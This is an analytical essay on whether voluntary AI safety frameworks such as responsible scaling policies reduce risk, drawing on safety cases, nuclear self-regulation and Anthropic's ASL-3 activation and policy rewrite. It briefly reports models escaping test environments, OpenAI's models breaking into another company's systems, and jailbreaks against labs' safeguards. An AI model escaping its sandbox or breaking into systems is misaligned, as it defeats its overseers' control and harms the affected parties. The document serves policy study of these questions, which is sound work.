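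Britain's armed forces also used safety cases, and the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft failed badly. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, concluded that leaking fuel had probably met a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the fleet's safety case a couple of years before the fire, and it should have identified this danger. But BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser had not checked the work properly. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying.

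An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating the good behaviour of earlier models as proof that the next one is safe. A bad safety case can be worse than none if it leads managers to believe that someone has already looked for the danger.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, complained in 2011 that writing on safety cases was mostly opinion and advice on how to prepare them, with very little data on whether they work. She also warned that people asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Regulators usually introduce safety cases across a whole industry at once, along with other reforms, so the effect of the safety cases is hard to isolate. Researchers could still test part of the method by planting errors in realistic safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

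The US Navy has a better record with a stricter system. It lost about one submarine every three years to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, when the *Thresher* sank. It then created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies a submarine only if there is objective evidence for the quality of its design, materials and construction. It has not lost a certified submarine since. Better technology probably explains some of this, but SUBSAFE also limits what managers responsible for cost and schedule can do. They can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and another authority enforces the rules.

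### Which conditions hold for AI developers

King and Lenox concluded that voluntary codes may need sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders". In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King adds that successful programmes also have impartial evaluation and a forum for revising the rules. The nuclear institute had further advantages that AI developers mostly lack.

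| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990s | Nuclear institute | AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider can punish poor performance | Hardly | Yes, the regulator can close plants | Partly |
| Experts inspect from inside | No | Yes | Only with the company's permission |
| One company's accident threatens the rest | Mainly their reputation | Yes, their survival | Uncertain |
| Companies can share safety knowledge without helping rivals much | Sometimes | Mostly | Often not |
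| Inspectors can measure results | Yes, for emissions | Yes, for outages and shutdowns | Only in part |

California can fine developers for breaking their published commitments, a stronger penalty than the chemical association ever imposed. But when a commitment is vague, someone has to decide what counts as keeping it, which is also a weakness of Responsible Care's certification. The American government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June was closer to the nuclear regulator's power to close a plant, though it did not depend on a breach of Anthropic's framework.

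Shared exposure may be weaker in AI than in nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak argue that nuclear utilities feared closure because there were other ways to make electricity, whereas banks could expect governments to keep the financial system running. As more businesses come to depend on AI, developers may become more like banks in this respect. From 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices.

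Nuclear utilities also had less to gain from taking risks, because regulators set their prices and most didn't compete with each other. AI developers compete, and what an inspector learns about one company's training methods could be very valuable to another.

The small number of frontier developers should make a joint inspection body easier to organise, but it leaves researchers with little data. Suppose a dozen companies with frameworks had six serious incidents in a year, and a dozen otherwise similar companies without frameworks had 12. Even if frameworks made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would occur by chance about 12% of the time. In practice, there is no such group of similar companies without frameworks.

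AI also changes much faster than a nuclear plant. The institute's inspectors could return after two years and find the same reactor, often with the same known weaknesses. An AI developer may release several models in that time, with abilities that the previous inspectors never saw. An insurer would also have trouble setting a premium, since losses from older models might be of little use in predicting losses from the next one.

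Nuclear engineers could learn from emergency shutdowns, which were common enough to count and which every plant recorded. The closest equivalents in AI are escapes from test environments and other unauthorised actions by models, but developers mostly define, detect and disclose these themselves. A company that looks harder for them can therefore appear less safe than one that hardly looks, much as careful reporting may have made some members of Responsible Care appear to pollute more than they did.

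## Indirect routes by which a voluntary framework might lower risk

A framework could lower risk even if the safeguards it lists are inadequate, by changing what the company's staff, its rivals and governments do. The people who developed the idea expected much of the benefit to come this way. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's first framework, argues that widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain that risk.

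METR credits much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and thanks Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, for help with the framing. In 2023, Christiano thought a very good policy, properly implemented, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe, giving companies time to manage the danger or pause. He also said he would have serious reservations about such policies if he thought they made regulation harder.

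Christiano, Karnofsky, METR and Anthropic describe the indirect benefits in slightly different ways, but between them they propose five routes.

| Route | How it would lower risk | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing function | Staff build a safeguard sooner because the company can't launch without it | Safeguards named in the policy arrive earlier than they otherwise would |
| Imitation | Rivals adopt similar policies to keep up | Similar policies, then similar safeguards |
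| Testbed for regulation | Companies work out the details, and lawmakers then require them of everyone | Laws that contain what companies already do |
| Shared understanding | A crossed threshold convinces others that a danger has arrived | Governments and other companies act after a crossing |
| Information | Outsiders can examine the plan and find its faults | Companies correct what outsiders find |

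### Making safety work a condition of launch

Protecting a model against jailbreaks takes work from many departments, most of which have other priorities. Engineers have to build filters into every product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters block, decide who gets an exemption, and make sure that partners hosting the model run the same filters. If one group doesn't cooperate, the protection is incomplete. A policy that forbids launching without the filters gives everyone the same deadline. Karnofsky thinks a weaker incentive can also work, because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly associated with safety.

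The best test so far came in May 2025, when Anthropic first applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of the two sets of protections its policy then defined in detail. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began the work before any of its models required it. In October 2024 Anthropic had published a plan with four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of finished exchanges, and a procedure for quickly patching new jailbreaks. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* described filters, monitoring and rapid patching that closely followed the plan.

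Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers would run only approved software. A less common measure limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are very large files, this limit would make copying them slow, and Anthropic could notice a theft and cut the connection before it finished. At one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte takes more than 11 days. Anthropic described its first version of these limits as preliminary.

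This sequence of policy, plan, safeguards and launch is what the theory predicts. Anthropic credits the policy with giving it an incentive to develop the filters. Karnofsky, who has worked on the policy full-time since January 2025, also thinks researchers prioritized the filters largely because of the policy. He has an interest in believing this, since he helped invent such policies and works for the company. But he also admits he is unsure whether the filters were worth the effort, which makes his account somewhat more credible.

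Anthropic would probably have built similar filters eventually, even without its policy. In 2026 it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, although the policy had no threshold for hacking, so it would likely have acted on biological weapons without a threshold too. The policy's main effect may therefore have been to bring the filters forward. If it brought them forward by a year, the benefit was a year of protection. In the worked example, where safeguards remove 36% of a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, that would lower the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 2,800.

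Having a framework isn't enough to produce strong safeguards. Google DeepMind and xAI both had one when FAR.AI tested their models and easily broke the safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that these policies depend on staff who take them seriously. The pressure may also fade after launch, or not reach parts of the company that the public doesn't see. Anthropic's filters, for example, missed its exchanges with contractors for almost a year.

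### When the company can change the condition

A company can also meet its own deadline by relaxing the requirement. Eight days before announcing ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor because the earlier version had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights couldn't steal them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without its limits on outgoing data. If he is right, Anthropic had to do little to meet the standard it finally adopted. Trying to reach the higher standard still led it to expand its security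 work, but he worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from routine improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's announcement of 18 August with Anthropic's statement four days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI's framework still required stronger safeguards during development at its Critical level, whereas six months earlier Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause.

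That contrast fits the theory, but it involves only two companies, and OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. Several senior safety staff had already left. If Freedman is right, the risk of losing staff may have mattered more than the policy, although a published threshold gives employees something definite to cite when they object.

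### Whether rivals copied

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. This could be very valuable. In the earlier two-company example, safeguards reduced the risk by 7% when one company installed them and by 65% when both did.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. By early 2026, GovAI counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with frameworks, and thought many had modelled theirs on Anthropic's. The companies substantially agree about what a framework should cover. For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 of the 12 address the security of model weights.

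Many of these companies would probably have published something even if Anthropic hadn't. METR was already discussing the idea with several organisations in September 2023, and notes that Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a California state senator had talked publicly about responsible scaling. Most of the other frameworks came after companies promised them at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Anthropic may have influenced that promise by showing that a company could publish such a policy, but METR and the governments involved deserve some credit too.

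It is less clear that companies copied the safeguards. Anthropic reports that some rivals have introduced biological weapons filters similar to its own, and imitation of this kind would directly lower risk. But the large differences in FAR.AI's tests suggest that copying a rival's document is much easier than matching its level of protection.

Karnofsky used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies. He now expects committed employees at some companies to do good work that other companies then feel pressure to match. In its rewritten policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's mitigation if it has strong evidence that the mitigation is more effective and the cost is comparable. GovAI would like other companies to make the same promise. Companies could keep it only if they knew how well each other's safeguards worked, so public comparisons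 like FAR.AI's would make the promise more useful.

### From company policy to law

METR saw voluntary policies as practice for regulation. Companies would find out which tests to run, how often to run them, and which protections suited which dangers. Governments could then copy the methods that worked and hire people who had used them. Karnofsky adds that it is easier to require something companies already do, because in his experience policymakers care a great deal about whether a measure would slow the industry.

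The rules that followed fit this theory well. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all call for developers to have a safety framework, and GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these rules. A company that signs the Code even agrees to proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. But lawmakers have mostly required a process rather than a particular level of protection, which few companies could have shown them how to achieve.

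Governments would have regulated AI to some extent anyway. The EU was negotiating its AI Act before Anthropic published its policy. The frameworks therefore probably affected what the rules contain more than whether they exist. Without them, lawmakers might have borrowed from nuclear licensing or limited the computing power used to train a model. Such rules could have been much stricter, but they might not have passed.

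Writing frameworks into law prevents companies from simply abandoning them. The protection is limited, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for their legal obligations. Anthropic's is called the Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeping it separate let the company rewrite its more ambitious voluntary policy in February 2026 while still having a framework to satisfy the law.

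### Convincing others that a danger has arrived

METR designed if-then commitments to appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, companies would stop only when a model was dangerous, which both groups could accept. Anthropic hoped that if a model crossed a threshold, this would produce evidence it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act.

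Anthropic now considers this part of the theory largely unsuccessful. By 2025, its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't enough to make a strong case that the risk was high, and longer studies couldn't keep up with new model releases. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

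A cautious company has to add protections when it enters this zone, but it can't persuade sceptics until it has passed through it. Karnofsky thinks the original plan wrongly assumed that there would be one clear line, early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince governments. He wrote that more than nine months after activating its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk they guarded against was high.

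Governments reacted to models with strong hacking abilities in 2026, when the evidence of danger was much clearer. The Future of Life Institute attributes the alarm among leaders in government, finance and technology to what such systems had already done. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so a crossed threshold can't explain the reaction to its models. Real demonstrations of hacking seem to have been more persuasive than thresholds.

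### Giving outsiders something to check

Frameworks have had more success as a source of information. Karnofsky found that writing the public report on ASL-3 helped Anthropic because staff had to collect evidence from many teams and could see which parts of the argument were weakest. Later, when someone proposed changing a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. That gives staff a reason not to weaken a safeguard, but still allows them to change it.

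Outsiders have also corrected what Anthropic published. METR's earlier reviews seem to have led to changes. Five days after METR questioned Anthropic's position, the company declared the threshold for automated research met, though it may already have decided to. These cases are good evidence that scrutiny makes published arguments more accurate, but weaker evidence that the models became safer, since a company can correct its risk assessment without improving its protections.

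Companies published some of this information before they had risk reports, and GovAI notes that SB 53 and the EU Code now require documents that appear broadly similar. Anthropic has added a structured explanation of why it decided to proceed, including for models it uses only internally. GovAI found no other frontier company that did this. It also notes that Anthropic shares unredacted reports with staff who have regular clearance, so those employees can check claims that the public can't. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

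### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy. He led the work on version 3.0, which came out a year after he began. In its announcement, Anthropic counted its stronger safeguards, the spread of similar policies and the new laws as successes. It said it changed the policy because the evidence about danger was too ambiguous to persuade others, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and the company couldn't meet some of the higher requirements alone.

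Security was the clearest example of the third problem. RAND concluded that its highest security level, meant to stop attacks by the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future standards loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to secure the company against state attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. He thinks a company that paused alone, before it could show others that the danger was real, would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He also found that the distant standards gave Anthropic's teams little practical direction,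 whereas the ASL-3 target for jailbreaks was difficult but achievable.

The earlier promise to pause always had exceptions. In 2023 METR suggested that a company could continue development if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and the company had exhausted other ways of stopping them. But it would have to tell its staff, board and governments that its own development was no longer safe. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency, and its second let the company lower its protections if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections.

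Many people understood Anthropic to have promised that it would pause alone if necessary, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive defended the company's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy by saying it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a matter of trust. He points out that Karnofsky, who considers the old approach mistaken, wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

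The new policy relies on risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. By 2 April, 37 days after publishing the first roadmap, Anthropic had achieved two goals. It had launched research projects on unconventional ways to secure its systems and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals were easy compared with securing model weights, so meeting them is little evidence that the fear of embarrassment alone will make a company do difficult work. Anthropic has since set more detailed goals for the research projects.

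GovAI disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but became more favourable, because Anthropic hadn't lowered any protection already in place and GovAI had doubted that the company would ever pause alone. It still thinks dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a much stronger warning than a report explaining why the company was going ahead. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have added less demanding promises, such as a minimum investment in its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. If competition is the main obstacle to pausing, Anthropic has a strong reason to press harder for regulation.

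In the rewrite, Anthropic kept the requirements it could reasonably meet and dropped those that might have stopped its work for years. The dropped requirements applied to more capable models, so the forcing function of a voluntary policy may weaken as models become more dangerous.

### Whether the retreat spread

Critics argue that Anthropic's retreat has damaged other companies' policies too. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found weaker pause commitments at four companies. Its reviewers thought that Google DeepMind had effectively dropped the commitments in its earlier frameworks, that Meta had also backtracked, and that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the panel includes several researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced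 AI. Those concerns may affect how harshly they judge the changes, but anyone can check the wording of the policies.

It is harder to show that Anthropic caused the other companies' changes. OpenAI had added its clause about competitors by April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI could have been following an earlier example, since Anthropic had broadened its own exception in October 2024. But both companies, like Google DeepMind and Meta, faced the same competition and could have reached the same conclusion separately. GovAI's fear that others would use the rewrite as an excuse is plausible but unproven.

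OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training alone, six months after Anthropic's rewrite, also counts against a simple race to the bottom.

### How a framework could make things worse

A framework could reassure people who ought to be worried. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right*, a 2023 defence of responsible scaling policies, feared that policymakers would view these policies too favourably because supporters described an ideal version while companies adopted weaker ones. Christiano had a similar concern about the word "responsible". In October 2023, after readers complained, METR edited its explanation of the policies to make clear that it didn't regard them as a substitute for regulation.

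These worries show that the confusion was possible, but nobody appears to have measured whether frameworks reassured policymakers. Researchers could test this by showing officials the same evidence about a model's dangers, with and without the company's framework, and asking how urgently the government should act. Without such a study, there is little reason to be confident that the effect is either large or negligible.

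Frameworks might also displace stricter law. A company can tell legislators that it already manages the risk, or persuade them to require only what it already does. SB 53 lends this concern some support because it relies heavily on companies' own frameworks and became weaker after industry lobbying. But hostility to regulation in Washington would have obstructed stricter federal rules whether or not companies had frameworks. In November 2026, 14 months after SB 53 became law, California announced steps towards mandatory safety standards. If it adopts them, SB 53 will look more like a step towards stricter rules than a replacement for them.

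Some critics think the greater loss was that people concerned about AI worked on conditional policies instead of campaigning for direct limits on development. That campaign might have achieved more, or nothing at all. Christiano said it would give him serious reservations if a framework made regulation harder. That outcome is possible, but there is not much evidence of it so far.

There is better evidence that frameworks discourage companies from declaring a threshold crossed. Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing one of the higher thresholds could have required a pause. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below those thresholds or that protections were on track, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. His account is valuable because he is admitting a problem at his own employer, but it also supports the policy change he wanted.

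Anthropic's last decision under the old rules shows why the pressure matters. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold and the accompanying requirement for a written case about misalignment. The decision about Opus 4.6 may well have been correct, but the people making it knew that the opposite finding could hurt the company.

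Making the consequences of crossing a threshold less severe hasn't fully removed the incentive to report being below it. Anthropic's new policy doesn't require a pause when the company crosses the threshold for automated research, yet Anthropic expressed more confidence in its public August report than in its private one that it remained below that threshold. The difference could reflect the same incentive, or the ordinary difficulty of summarising an uncertain estimate.

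Companies sometimes accept restrictions before they know that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 before it knew whether Claude Opus 4 required it, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra as soon as it couldn't rule out the Critical level. But Anthropic had already built its safeguards, and OpenAI decided within 25 days that its own safeguards were sufficient. A company is probably much more tempted to conclude that a model is below a threshold when it has no safeguards ready and might need years to develop them.
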